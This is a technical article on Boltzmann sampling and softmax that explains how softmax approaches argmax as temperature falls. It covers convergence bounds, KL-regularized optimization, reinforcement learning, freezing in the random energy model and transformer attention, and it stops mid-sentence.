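# The zero-temperature limit of Boltzmann sampling: how softmax becomes argmax

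## What are Boltzmann sampling, softmax and temperature?

Boltzmann sampling picks an option at random, with higher-scoring options more likely to be picked. A number called the temperature sets how much the scores matter. At high temperature the scores barely affect the choice, and at low temperature the best option is picked almost every time. The formula comes from physics. Ludwig Boltzmann used it in 1868 for the probability that a system in thermal equilibrium occupies a state of a given energy, and Josiah Willard Gibbs gave the standard treatment in a 1902 textbook. Psychologists and economists later used it to model how people choose. In machine learning it is the last layer of a classifier and a rule for trying out actions in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). It also describes the language model that results when training rewards some responses over others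 but penalizes changes from the starting model.

### The formula

Start with a set of options x, which may be moves in a game, routes to a goal or whole answers to a question. The reference distribution q gives each option's probability before any optimization. It can be uniform, or a prior belief, or the output distribution of a base language model. The reward r(x) is the score that favours some options over others. Physicists work with energy instead, which is minus the reward, so the states they expect to see are the low-energy ones. The inverse temperature β is one divided by the temperature, and it multiplies the reward. The tilted distribution, also known as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, is then

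p_β(x) = q(x) · exp(β·r(x)) / Z(β), where Z(β) = Σ q(x) · exp(β·r(x)).

The denominator Z(β), the partition function, is the average of exp(β·r) under q. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Softmax is the special case where there are finitely many options and q is uniform. The reference probabilities then cancel, so each option's probability is its exponential divided by the sum of all the exponentials.

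Take three options, A, B and C, with rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0 and a uniform q.

| β | A (reward 1.0) | B (reward 0.9) | C (reward 0) | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00003 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | below 10⁻⁴³ | about 22,000 |

C drops out early, while B, which is nearly as good as A, hangs on until β is large. The last column explains why. Divide p_β(x) by p_β(y) and the partition function cancels:

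p_β(x) / p_β(y) = [q(x) / q(y)] · exp(β·(r(x) − r(y))).

The odds between two options are their reference odds times the exponential of β times their reward difference, regardless of the other options. A's reward is 0.1 higher than B's, so at β = 10 the exponent is 1 and the odds are e, about 2.7. A's reward is 1.0 higher than C's, so at the same β the odds are e¹⁰. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the odds, because the differences stay the same.

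The cancellation is useful in training language models, where Z is a sum over every possible response and estimating it takes a lot of computation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a training method based on comparisons between pairs of responses, in which Z cancels and does not need to be computed.

The formula also shows that, whatever an option's reward, tilting cannot give it any probability if q(x) = 0, or reduce its probability to zero at finite β if q(x) > 0.

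### Softmax is a soft argmax

The name "softmax" is misleading because the function approximates the argmax, not the max. The max of a list of rewards is the highest reward. The argmax is the set of options that attain it, the maximizer set M, which holds more than one option when several tie for best. In the example, the max is 1.0 and the argmax is {A}. Softmax returns probabilities over options, and the argmax can be written in the same form, as (1, 0, 0). *On the Properties of the Softmax Function* (Gao and Pavel, 2017) traces the word to a blend of "soft" and "argmax".

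The max also has a soft version, the log-sum-exp function, (1/β) · log Σ exp(β·r(x)). For n options, it exceeds the highest reward by at most (log n)/β, so it approaches the max as β grows. In the example, it is 1.82 at β = 1 and 1.03 at β = 10. Gao and Pavel warn that some of the optimization literature also calls this function "softmax".

### The trade-off that the tilted distribution solves

So far the formula is a recipe. It is also the answer to an optimization problem, and stating the problem takes a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. The usual one is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler), the average log-ratio of the two distributions:

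KL(μ‖q) = Σ μ(x) · log(μ(x) / q(x)).

KL divergence is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2. It is zero when μ and q are the same distribution and positive otherwise. It is infinite if μ gives positive probability to an outcome that q gives zero probability. It is not symmetric, so swapping μ and q can change its value. In the example, always choosing A has a divergence of log 3, about 1.10 nats, from the uniform q.

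Now suppose that a chooser wants high expected reward but pays for moving away from q, at a price of 1/β per nat. For any distribution μ over the options, the net payoff is

J(μ) = E_μ[r] − (1/β) · KL(μ‖q).

The tilted distribution p_β maximizes J, and no other distribution does. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) has a proof of a few lines. Fold the reward into the logarithm, which turns J(μ) into (1/β) · Σ μ(x) · log(q(x)·exp(β·r(x)) / μ(x)). By the definition of the tilted distribution, q(x)·exp(β·r(x)) equals Z(β)·p_β(x). Substituting gives

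J(μ) = (1/β) · log Z(β) − (1/β) · KL(μ‖p_β).

The first term does not depend on μ. The second is a penalty that is zero only at μ = p_β. So p_β is the unique maximizer, the maximum value is (1/β) · log Z(β), and any other μ gives a value lower by exactly (1/β) times its divergence from p_β. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the same result from one identity about KL divergences, without calculus.

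In the example, the best achievable payoff (reward minus penalty) at β = 1 is 0.72. Always choosing A gives the full reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of 1.10, for a payoff of about −0.10. At β = 100, the penalty for the same policy is only 0.011, and its payoff is within a millionth of the optimum for that β.

No distribution with the same expected reward as p_β has a smaller divergence from q, because it would then have a higher J. Varying β therefore traces the best available tradeoff between reward and divergence. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) build a theory of limited decision-makers on this tradeoff in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. In it, q is what the agent would do without deliberating, the KL term is the penalty for deliberating, and β measures how much deliberation the agent is capable of. The mathematics does not depend on this interpretation, and they say they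 are assuming that one parameter can represent limits as different as time, memory and attention.

### Why expected reward never falls as β rises

A larger β makes divergence cheaper, so one would expect the chooser to buy more reward. The derivatives confirm it. Differentiating log Z(β) once gives the expected reward under p_β, and differentiating again gives the variance of the reward under p_β. The second derivative of log Z is the first derivative of expected reward, so

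d/dβ of E[r] = Var[r] ≥ 0.

Because variance cannot be negative, expected reward never falls as β increases. It stays constant only if every option that q allows has the same reward. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) uses this fact to steer an image generator by adjusting β. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) states that the divergence of p_β from q changes at a rate of β times the variance, so it never falls either when β is positive.

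| β | Expected reward | Variance of reward | KL from q (nats) | (1/β) · log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.798 | 0.125 | 0.076 | 0.722 |
| 10 | 0.973 | 0.002 | 0.516 | 0.921 |
| 100 | 0.999995 | 0.0000005 | 1.098 | 0.989 |

As β increases, the average reward rises, but the probability of an individual option may not. The probability of an option x changes at the rate p_β(x) · (r(x) − E[r]), so it rises while the option's reward is above the average and falls once the average exceeds that reward. For example, the probability of B rises from 0.33 at β = 0 to a peak of 0.42 near β = 2.2, where the average reaches B's reward of 0.9, and then falls. Only the options in M have rewards that the average never exceeds.

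Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, proves the same monotonicity for agents that act over many steps in a finite environment with discounted rewards. He compares the optimal policies at two temperatures. Each policy does at least as well as the other at its own temperature, and combining these two inequalities implies that the policy at higher β gets at least as much reward.

At β = 0 every exponential equals 1, so p_β equals q. When β is negative, the tilt reverses and p_β minimizes J instead of maximizing it. At β = −10 the worst option, C, has probability 0.9998. Negative values are occasionally useful. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) allows β ≤ 0 for cases where the available reward may be badly misaligned with the one the designers want.

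### Why exponentials?

Many other rules favour better options without always taking the best one. For example, an agent could choose the best option nine times in ten and otherwise pick at random. Pitis argues for the exponential from axioms about how an agent should choose.

The first axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, says that the ratio between the probabilities of two options may depend only on the difference between their rewards, and so not on which other options are available. The second, monotonicity, says that an option with a higher reward than another gets a strictly higher probability. With at least three options, softmax is the only rule that satisfies both axioms. To see why, let ψ(d) be the probability ratio between two options whose rewards differ by d. The ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C must equal the ratio of A to C, so ψ(d₁) · ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂).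 The only increasing functions that turn sums into products are exponentials, so ψ(d) = exp(β·d) for some positive β. With only two options, this equation doesn't arise, and many other increasing functions would satisfy the axioms. Pitis credits this step to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who published it in 1959. A non-uniform q requires a looser version of the first axiom, in which the ratio also includes the factor q(x)/q(y).

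Some sensible-looking rules violate independence. One is Thompson sampling, a popular method for balancing exploration against reward, which draws a plausible value for each option from the agent's beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. In Pitis's example, one option is equally likely to be worth 2 or 5, and another 0 or 4. Thompson sampling picks the first three times in four, odds of 3 to 1. Adding a third option that is always worth 3 lowers the odds between the first two to 2 to 1, though nothing about either has changed.

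The two axioms determine the choice probabilities but not the trade-off behind them. Pitis needs matching axioms about a menu's value to derive that trade-off. The crucial one says that an option's probability depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it. The result is a bonus for randomness equal to 1/β times the entropy of the choice, which for a uniform q is the same as the KL penalty up to a constant. Pitis concedes that the assumption is strong. In the example, at β = 1, deleting C lowers the menu's value by 0.18 but raises the average reward of the softmax choice from 0.80 to 0.95. An agent that cared only about reward would prefer the menu without C, so the axiom makes sense only for an agent that places some value on having options.

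Argmax fails the monotonicity axiom because it gives B and C the same probability, zero, although B is better. The axioms therefore support softmax at every finite β but exclude its limit, argmax. They do not determine which β to use.

### Duplicates

The independence assumption fails when options resemble one another. Pitis imagines a language model with eleven equally good responses, where ten paraphrase one answer and the eleventh gives a different one. Softmax gives the paraphrased answer a total probability of 91% and the other 9%, only because the first appears ten times.

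People do not always choose as the Boltzmann model predicts. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked 80 online participants to pick a route around an obstacle. The first group saw one good route on each side, and 47.5% went left. The second group saw two additional routes on the right that closely resembled the one already there. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% did, a statistically significant difference. The paper's own model, which gives less weight to routes that are similar to many others, predicts 47.5%. The data are consistent with that prediction, although a group of 37 people was too small to detect a modest error.

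The problem also affects the training of reward models, which usually learn from pairwise comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, a softmax with two options. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the standard method is not robust to near-duplicates, because adding one can noticeably change the rewards of unrelated responses. The paper describes a remedy that gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others.

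Part of this problem comes more from q than from the exponential. If the ten paraphrases together have a reference probability of one half, the two answers are equally likely. Ortega and colleagues show that dividing an option into finer ones leaves Z unchanged, provided that the finer options split the original's reference probability and together keep its value. The model of Bobu and colleagues also has this form, since dividing each exponential by the local density of routes amounts to choosing a q that is small where routes are dense. But someone still has to decide which options count as the same, because the formula doesn't determine this.

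### Two meanings of β

Papers on training language models often use β for the weight on the KL divergence instead of the multiplier on reward. Rafailov and colleagues write the objective as expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, so their solution has exp(r/β) where the formula above has exp(β·r). Dymetman uses the same convention. β is the temperature in these papers, so a β of 0.1 corresponds to an inverse temperature of 10, and the zero-temperature limit is β going to zero. Gao and Pavel write the inverse temperature as λ, and Ortega and colleagues write it as α.

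Even after conversion, β values from different papers are comparable only if the rewards are on the same scale. Only the product of β and the reward enters the formula, as Pitis points out, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. If the three options had rewards of 100, 90 and 0, A would already have its probability of 0.99995 at β = 1.

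## Why does probability pile up on the best options, and how fast?

When two options have different rewards, the odds in favor of the better one grow exponentially in β. With finitely many options, those with the highest reward therefore hold all the probability in the limit β → ∞. The proof takes one division and also gives the rate of convergence.

### The proof for finitely many options

Write r* for the highest reward and q(M) for the total reference probability of the maximizer set M, and suppose that every option has a positive reference probability. Dividing the numerator and the denominator of p_β(x) by exp(β·r*) gives

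p_β(x) = q(x) · exp(−β·(r* − r(x))) / [q(M) + Σ q(y) · exp(−β·(r* − r(y)))],

where the sum runs over the options y outside M. Every exponent is now zero or negative. For an option in M the exponent is zero, so the numerator stays at q(x) however large β becomes. For any other option the numerator shrinks to zero. The sum in the denominator has finitely many terms and they all shrink to zero, which leaves q(M). So p_β(x) tends to q(x)/q(M) for options in M and to zero for the rest.

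The limit is the reference distribution restricted to M and rescaled. If M contains only one option, that option gets all the probability. If q is uniform and m options tie for best, each gets 1/m, which *Adaptive Universal Generalized PageRank Graph Neural Network* (2020) shows with the same division. Softmax gives two options with equal rewards equal probabilities at every temperature, so the statement in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) that all the probability goes to the first maximizer in the list is right only when there is one maximizer.

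With finitely many options, there is a highest reward, and the next highest is lower by a positive gap Δ. How fast probability piles up on the best options depends on Δ.

### An exponential bound

Compare the chance of drawing an option outside M with the chance of drawing one inside it. The odds are the sum in the denominator above divided by q(M). Every option outside M trails by at least Δ, so each exponential in the sum is at most exp(−βΔ). A probability never exceeds the corresponding odds, and therefore

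p_β(outside M) ≤ [q(outside M) / q(M)] · exp(−βΔ).

The probability that p_β assigns outside M is also the total variation distance between p_β and its limit, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. All the exponentials are equal inside M, so p_β keeps the proportions of q there at every β and differs from its limit only because some probability remains outside M.

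The exponent in the bound is exact. The runners-up, whose reward is r* − Δ, contribute a constant multiple of exp(−βΔ) to the odds, so the true odds and the bound differ by at most a constant factor.

In the three-option example from the previous section (A, B and C, with rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0), Δ is 0.1 and the bound is 2·exp(−β/10). At β = 100, the bound is 0.00009 and the true probability of B or C is 0.000045. The bound is about twice the true probability because it is calculated as if C had the same reward as B. At β = 1, the bound is 1.8, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

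Solving for β gives the inverse temperature that guarantees an error of at most ε. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) uses the version for n options, a uniform q and one winner:

β ≥ (log(n − 1) + log(1/ε)) / Δ.

For an error of 1% in the example, this asks for β = 53, while 46 is actually enough. Each further tenfold reduction in error costs another 23. The gap matters much more than the number of options: halving Δ doubles the required β, while doubling the number of options adds only about 0.7/Δ. (The logarithm can still be large when the options are all the possible responses of a language model.)

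The same reasoning applies to any group of top options. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the difference between softmax over the full list and softmax over the group alone shrinks exponentially as the gap grows between the best option and the best one outside the group. In the example, C trails A by 1.0, so by β = 4.6 its probability is below 1%, and A and B split the rest 61 to 39. B falls below 1% only when β is ten times as large.

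### A bound that ignores the gap

In most problems, Δ is unknown. Another bound doesn't require Δ, but it limits the reward lost rather than the probability of missing M. It holds because p_β maximizes expected reward minus 1/β times its KL divergence from q, measured in nats.

Since p_β has the best net payoff of all distributions, it does at least as well as q restricted to M. That rival earns the full r*. Restricting q to M multiplies each surviving probability by 1/q(M), so its divergence from q is log(1/q(M)). Hence

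E[r] − (1/β) · KL(p_β‖q) ≥ r* − (1/β) · log(1/q(M)).

The KL term on the left is never negative, so dropping it keeps the inequality true. Rearranging gives

r* − E[r] ≤ (1/β) · log(1/q(M)).

For n options with one winner and a uniform q, the expected shortfall is at most log(n)/β.

*Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) derives the log(n)/β bound with a different argument that also limits the probability of a large shortfall. The average of exp(β·(r* − r)) under p_β is at most 1/q(M), because the exponentials in p_β cancel those being averaged. Jensen's inequality then gives the bound on the expected shortfall. Markov's inequality shows from the same average that a draw falls short by s or more with probability at most exp(−βs)/q(M). With a thousand options and one best option, a shortfall above 12/β has probability below 1%.

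In *Optimal Approximation*, Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020) trace the rule "set β to log(n)/δ to lose at most δ on average" to McSherry and Talwar's work on privacy, where small changes in the rewards must not affect the choice too strongly. Epasto and colleagues prove that any rule with the same average guarantee is at least as sensitive as softmax, up to a constant factor, when sensitivity is measured by the change in the probabilities' ratios. The bound of δ on the loss holds only on average, because softmax gives even the worst option some probability at every finite β.

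| β | Probability of B or C | Bound 2·exp(−β/10) | Reward shortfall | Bound log(3)/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.81 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.027 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.013 | 0.00067 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.000045 | 0.000091 | 0.0000045 | 0.011 |

At β = 100, the gap-free bound is about 2,400 times too high, nearly all because it drops the KL term. Keeping the term gives 0.000005, which is very close to the true value, but computing it requires knowing p_β.

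Weed (2018), in *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming*, avoids this problem by bounding the shortfall in terms of itself. Every draw outside M falls short of the optimum by at least Δ, so a small shortfall means little probability lies outside M. Then p_β is close to its limit and the term in question is small, which makes the shortfall smaller still. Solving the resulting inequality gives an exponential rate. The argument doesn't need a formula for p_β, so it covers any bounded linear program (minimizing a linear function under linear constraints) with an entropy penalty.

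### When each bound is the useful one

Weed's exponential bound applies once β reaches (1 + log n)/Δ when every distribution over the n options is feasible. He uses a simple case to show that some such threshold is unavoidable. If one option is better by Δ than n − 1 equally good others, its probability is 1/(1 + (n − 1)·exp(−βΔ)). With a thousand options and Δ = 1, that is 3% at β = 3.5, 50% at β = 6.9 and 99.4% at β = 12. The best option's probability stays small until β approaches log(n)/Δ, and then the total probability of the others falls exponentially.

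So the gap-free bound is more useful when Δ is unknown or β is below roughly log(n)/Δ, and the exponential bound is more useful beyond that. The gap-free bound can't be improved much without further assumptions. For any β, in a problem of Weed's kind with Δ = log(n − 1)/β, the sampler misses the best option exactly half the time and loses log(n − 1)/(2β) on average, about half of what the bound allows.

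Weed calls Δ "quite brittle" because a single almost-optimal option can make it tiny. If the example also had an option A′ with reward 0.9999, the gap would fall from 0.1 to 0.0001, and giving A a probability of 99% would take β = 46,000 instead of 46. Yet at β = 100, the sampler would split almost evenly between A and A′, and the expected shortfall would be only 0.00005. Weed therefore chooses a tolerance, counts every option within it as good enough, and measures the gap between that group and the rest. The shortfall is then at most the tolerance plus an exponentially small term.

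### Near-ties at every temperature

As the example with A′ illustrates, softmax converges to its limit for any fixed list of rewards, but no single β is large enough to bring it close to that limit for every list. The convergence is pointwise but not uniform. Gao and Pavel add the condition that the top rewards must not be too close.

With two options whose rewards differ by δ, the better one has probability 1/(1 + exp(−βδ)). If δ = 1/β, the split is 73 to 27. If δ is a tenth of that, it is about 52 to 48. Raising β narrows the range of reward differences that give nearly equal probabilities, but at any finite β, small enough differences still do.

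Softmax probabilities change continuously with the rewards, whereas argmax can switch from one option to another after an arbitrarily small change in reward. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that at β = 1, the probabilities change by at most half as much as the rewards do. At other temperatures the factor is β/2. Moving an option's probability from 1% to 99% therefore requires some reward to change by at least about 2/β.

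Near-ties barely reduce the expected reward, because picking the worse of two options loses less the closer their rewards are. With two options, the expected shortfall is δ/(1 + exp(βδ)), which is at most 0.28/β for any δ. The gap-free bound extends this to any finite list, so the expected reward converges uniformly even though the choice probabilities don't. A moderately large β is therefore good enough for someone who cares only about r, but it may not be for someone who needs to know which option the sampler will pick or who cares about something else on which near-tied options differ.

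### The soft maximum

The log-sum-exp function exceeds r* by at most the same log(n)/β. Gao and Pavel prove this by noting that the sum of exp(β·r(x)) over n options lies between its largest term, exp(β·r*), and n times that term. Taking logarithms and dividing by β then gives the bound.

The version with Z, which averages over q where log-sum-exp adds, approaches the maximum from below:

r* − (1/β) · log(1/q(M)) ≤ (1/β) · log Z(β) ≤ r*.

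The expected reward converges much faster than (1/β)·log Z. In the example at β = 100, the expected reward is 0.999995, but (1/β)·log Z is only 0.989 because it includes the penalty for moving away from q. That penalty is about log(3)/β, however large the gap is.

Without the averaging over q, that fixed term disappears when there is a single best option, and one quantity shows both rates. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (Felix Arredondo, Ucan Puc and Astengo Nouguez, 2026) compares k-means with a soft version of it. K-means sorts data points into k clusters by assigning each to the nearest cluster centre, while the soft version assigns each point by a softmax over minus the squared distances. At temperature T, their total losses over n points differ by at most n·T·log(k), wherever the centres are. If every point is closer to one centre than to any other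 by a margin of at least Δ in squared distance, the difference shrinks to the order of n·T·exp(−Δ/T). Experiments on sixteen datasets agree with both rates.

### Decisions that unfold over time

So far, the sampler has made one choice with fixed rewards. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, an agent moves through a series of states and picks an action in each. A reward that arrives t steps later is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor below 1. A policy specifies the probability of each action in each state. As before, the regularized problem is to maximize reward minus a penalty of 1/β for each nat of divergence from a reference policy in the states visited.

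The solution is again a Boltzmann distribution in each state, with the long-run value of an action in place of its reward. That value depends on how the agent will behave later, and so on β. In *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games*, Grill, Domingues and colleagues (2019) define each state's value as a log-sum-exp of action values, which in turn contain the log-sum-exps of the states that follow. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that this dependence on β causes a problem. Under their conditions the values are off by something of order 1/β, but the exponent multiplies them by β, so the error in the exponent need not fade as β grows, and the one-division proof no longer works.

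The gap-free argument still works, since it only compares the regularized optimum with an optimal policy. It shows that the loss in reward is at most 1/β times the divergence of an optimal policy from the reference policy, averaged over the states visited. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) credits Geist and colleagues (2019) with a bound of this kind for many penalties. For years the usual estimate was this one, which is proportional to temperature.

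Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the loss in fact falls exponentially. For finitely many states and actions, and β ≥ 1, they show that

C₁ · β^(−γc) · exp(−βΔ) ≤ loss ≤ C₂ · β^c · exp(−βΔ).

The constants C₁, C₂ and c depend on the problem but not on β. Δ is the smallest loss in discounted reward, over all states and suboptimal actions, from taking one suboptimal action and then acting optimally. With a single decision, Δ is the gap between the highest reward and the next highest. The upper and lower bounds have the same exponential factor, so a sharper analysis could not improve the exponent.

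The exponential law describes what eventually happens, but at moderate temperatures the older estimate can still be the better guarantee, because the powers of β can be large. The exponent c is the divergence of the limiting optimal policy from the reference policy, divided by 1 − γ. Suppose each state has ten actions, one of them optimal, the reference policy is uniform, and γ = 0.99. Then c is about 230. With Δ = 1, the factor β^c outweighs exp(−βΔ) until β reaches about 1,700. By then the older estimate guarantees a loss below 0.0014, in reward averaged over time.

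### Training time as inverse temperature

Müller and Cayci obtain their rates by treating β as time. As β increases, the regularized optimum traces a path through the space of policies, and the probability of an action changes at the rate

dπ(action | state)/dβ = π(action | state) · A(state, action) / (1 − γ),

where the advantage A is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. With a single decision this is the equation from the previous section, in which an option gains probability while its reward exceeds the average.

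The same equation describes training without a penalty by gradient flow, which is steepest ascent on the reward in continuous time. Distances between policies are measured by relative changes in the action probabilities, weighted by how often the agent visits each state. If training starts from the reference policy, the policy at time t is exactly the optimum of the regularized problem with β = t, so stopping early has the same effect as a KL penalty.

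Training proceeds in steps. The matching algorithm, natural policy gradient, multiplies each action's probability by exp(η·A/(1 − γ)) and rescales, where η is the step size. With a single decision, k such steps produce exactly the tilted distribution with β = ηk. In the three-option example, a thousand steps of size 0.1 bring option A's probability to 0.99995, the value for β = 100. With many states the match is no longer exact, but Müller and Cayci prove upper and lower bounds of the same form, with ηk in place of β up to a shift of one step. Their results assume exact gradients and a separate adjustable probability for every action in every state, neither of which holds for a neural network trained on samples.

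The exponential speed also depends on the penalty. Müller and Cayci find that the loss falls only as a power of β for a family of penalties that are more sensitive to small probabilities than KL is. One of these, based on the logarithm of each probability, gives a loss of order 1/β. Convergence can also be faster than exponential. When Felix Arredondo and colleagues replace the entropy in soft k-means with the Tsallis entropy of order 3/2, the assignments become exactly hard at any positive temperature T up to half the margin.

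Optimizing with a KL penalty for a finite number of steps introduces two errors. The penalty causes a bias of order exp(−βΔ), up to powers of β, and stopping after k steps leaves a distance from the regularized optimum that shrinks like exp(−ηk/(2β)). Lowering the temperature, which means raising β, reduces the first error but makes the second shrink more slowly. Müller and Cayci balance the two by letting β grow as the square root of ηk. The total error then falls exponentially in the square root of the number of steps, whereas earlier guarantees gave roughly log(k)/k. Under the same assumptions, unpenalized natural policy gradient is faster, with an error that falls exponentially in the number of steps.

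## Why can the best option stay unlikely at low temperature?

The option with the highest reward may still be drawn rarely if there are enough worse options, because their total probability can be much larger than its own.

### One rare best option

Suppose that one option has the highest reward and all the others trail it by exactly Δ. The best option has reference probability q(M), and the others have 1 − q(M) between them. The odds of drawing the best option are then

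[q(M) / (1 − q(M))] · exp(βΔ).

It holds half the probability when these odds equal 1, which happens at

β = log((1 − q(M)) / q(M)) / Δ.

If some of the others trail by more than Δ, the best option gets there sooner. The formula gives 6.9 for Weed's case of a thousand equally likely options with Δ = 1. For rarer options with the same lead, the values are:

| Reference probability of the best option | β for 1% | β for 50% | β for 99% |
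|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 9.2 | 13.8 | 18.4 |
| One in a billion | 16.1 | 20.7 | 25.3 |

The required β grows with the logarithm of the option's rarity, so making the option a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 to it. At β = 5, the one-in-a-million option is 148 times as likely as it was under q, but its probability is still only 0.00015.

### Reward against numbers

With more than two reward levels, the contest is between levels. Let m(s) be the total reference probability of all options with reward s. Adding up their tilted probabilities gives

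p_β(reward = s) = exp(β·s + log m(s)) / Z(β).

The most probable level is therefore the one that maximizes β·s + log m(s), and it may lie well below the highest reward.

Suppose that nearly all options have reward 0, one in a thousand has reward 1, and one in a billion has reward 1.5. At β = 15, 99.8% of draws have reward 1 and 0.2% have reward 1.5. Options with reward 1.5 are a million times rarer than those with reward 1, and their reward is only 0.5 higher, so they don't become the more probable group until β reaches about 27.6. If only one in ten million options had reward 1, that group would not be the most probable at any β. The draws would switch from mostly reward 0 to mostly reward 1.5 near β = 13.8.

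When the levels lie close together, the maximum is where β equals the rate at which log m(s) falls per unit of reward. If rewards under q have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v, log m(s) is −s²/(2v) plus a constant, so the typical reward of a draw is βv. With a finite list, this formula must fail once βv exceeds the highest reward in the list.

### The random energy model

The physicist Bernard Derrida introduced a model around 1980 that shows what happens at that point. He meant it as the simplest version of a spin glass, a type of disordered magnetic alloy. It has N spins that each point up or down, giving 2^N configurations, each with an independent random energy. In terms of rewards, there are 2^N options with equal reference probabilities, and each reward is an independent normal draw with mean 0. *A Representation of Gibbs Measure for the Random Energy Model* (Kratz and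 Picco, 2004) analyses the version in which the variance is N.

The first step is to count the options at each level. The average number with a reward near x·N is roughly

2^N · exp(−x²N/2) = exp(N · (log 2 − x²/2)).

If x is below √(2 log 2), about 1.177, the exponent is positive, so there are exponentially many such options, and their actual number is close to the average. Above 1.177, the average number shrinks exponentially, so most samples contain none, as *Linearization effect in multifractal analysis* (2010) points out. The best reward is therefore about 1.177·N.

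The second step is to multiply the count by exp(β·x·N), the weight of an option at that level. The exponent becomes N · (β·x + log 2 − x²/2), which is largest at x = β. As long as β is below 1.177, a typical draw has reward β·N, and about exp(N · (log 2 − β²/2)) options share nearly all the probability. For N = 100, this gives:

| β | Typical reward of a draw | Options sharing most of the probability |
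|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10³⁰ |
| 0.5 | 50 | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 100 | 2 × 10⁸ |
| above 1.177 | about 118 | a few |

These are leading-order estimates, and the best reward for N = 100 is closer to 115. At β = 0.5, the best option has more than twice the typical reward, but its probability is on the order of 10⁻¹¹.

At β = √(2 log 2) the most probable level reaches the end of the list. Better levels are empty, so raising β further only redistributes probability among the top few options. Physicists call this freezing. *The Quantum Adiabatic Algorithm applied to random optimization problems* (2012) calls it condensation and finds the critical temperature the same way, from the slope of the log-count at the end of the list.

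Kratz and Picco give the partition function on both sides of the transition. For large N and a uniform q, (1/N) · log Z(β) tends to β²/2 when β is below the freezing point and to β·√(2 log 2) − log 2 when β is above it. The two expressions have equal values and slopes at the freezing point. The slope is the expected reward divided by N, so as β increases, the expected reward rises smoothly until freezing and then stays at 1.177·N to leading order. With one rare best option, the expected reward instead jumps from one level to another around the crossover.

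For n options whose rewards have variance v, the freezing point is √(2 · log(n) / v). *Top Singular Value in Sum-Products of Random Matrices* (2026) scales the rewards so that v = log n, which makes the freezing point √2. If v stays at 1, the freezing point rises with the number of options.

### What stays random after freezing

Kratz and Picco prove that at any finite β above the freezing point, some probability remains outside the best option, and also outside any fixed number of top options. This happens because the top rewards are close together. For large N, the gap between the best reward and the second best has an exponential distribution with mean 1/√(2 log 2), about 0.85. On average, the next gap is half as large as the first, and the one after that is a third as large. These gaps do not grow with N, although the rewards do.

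How the top options divide the probability therefore depends on the random draw of the rewards, and a larger N doesn't average this out. At twice the freezing point, the runner-up has more than half the probability of the best option in 29% of lists and less than a tenth of it in 32%. According to *Finite size corrections in the random energy model and the replica approach* (2014), the chance that two independent draws pick the same option, averaged over lists, approaches 1 − β_c/β as N grows, where β_c is the freezing point. This average is 50% at twice the freezing point and 90% at ten times.

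Real rewards are rarely independent, since similar options tend to score similarly. Concetti and Franchini (2026), in *REM universality and Poisson-Dirichlet Gibbs weights for linear random energy*, study a model where each configuration's energy is a sum of contributions from its N spins, so configurations that share spins have correlated energies. They prove that a random selection of these configurations, still exponentially many, has the same kind of freezing and the same family of random weights as in the independent case. So freezing doesn't require independent energies, at least in this model with the random selection.

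### The order of limits

If one of n options is ahead by Δ and the other n − 1 are tied, the odds of drawing the best one are exp(βΔ)/(n − 1). Its probability tends to 1 if β goes to infinity with n fixed, but to 0 if n goes to infinity with β fixed, and letting β go to infinity afterwards doesn't change that. If both grow together, with β = c · log(n)/Δ, the limit is 0 for c below 1, one half for c = 1 and 1 for c above 1. The zero-temperature limit of a very large problem therefore depends on how fast β grows compared with the number of options.

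The two orders of limits can agree. Kratz and Picco show that in the random energy model, taking N to infinity first and β second still puts all the probability on the best option. In that model, the rewards spread out as options are added, which keeps the freezing point fixed. If the rewards instead have variance 1, the freezing point is √(2 log n), which exceeds any fixed β once there are enough options.

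### Attention over long inputs

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, normally keeps β fixed while the number of options grows. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a component called an attention head scores every token it has access to, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The head uses these weights to average information from those tokens. It doesn't sample, but the formula is the same, and the number of options is the length of the input.

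Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *softmax is not enough (for sharp out-of-distribution)*, prove that attention must spread out as inputs lengthen. Suppose that all n scores lie within a range of width δ. The numerator of any weight is at most exp(βδ) times as large as any single term in the denominator, and the denominator has n terms, so

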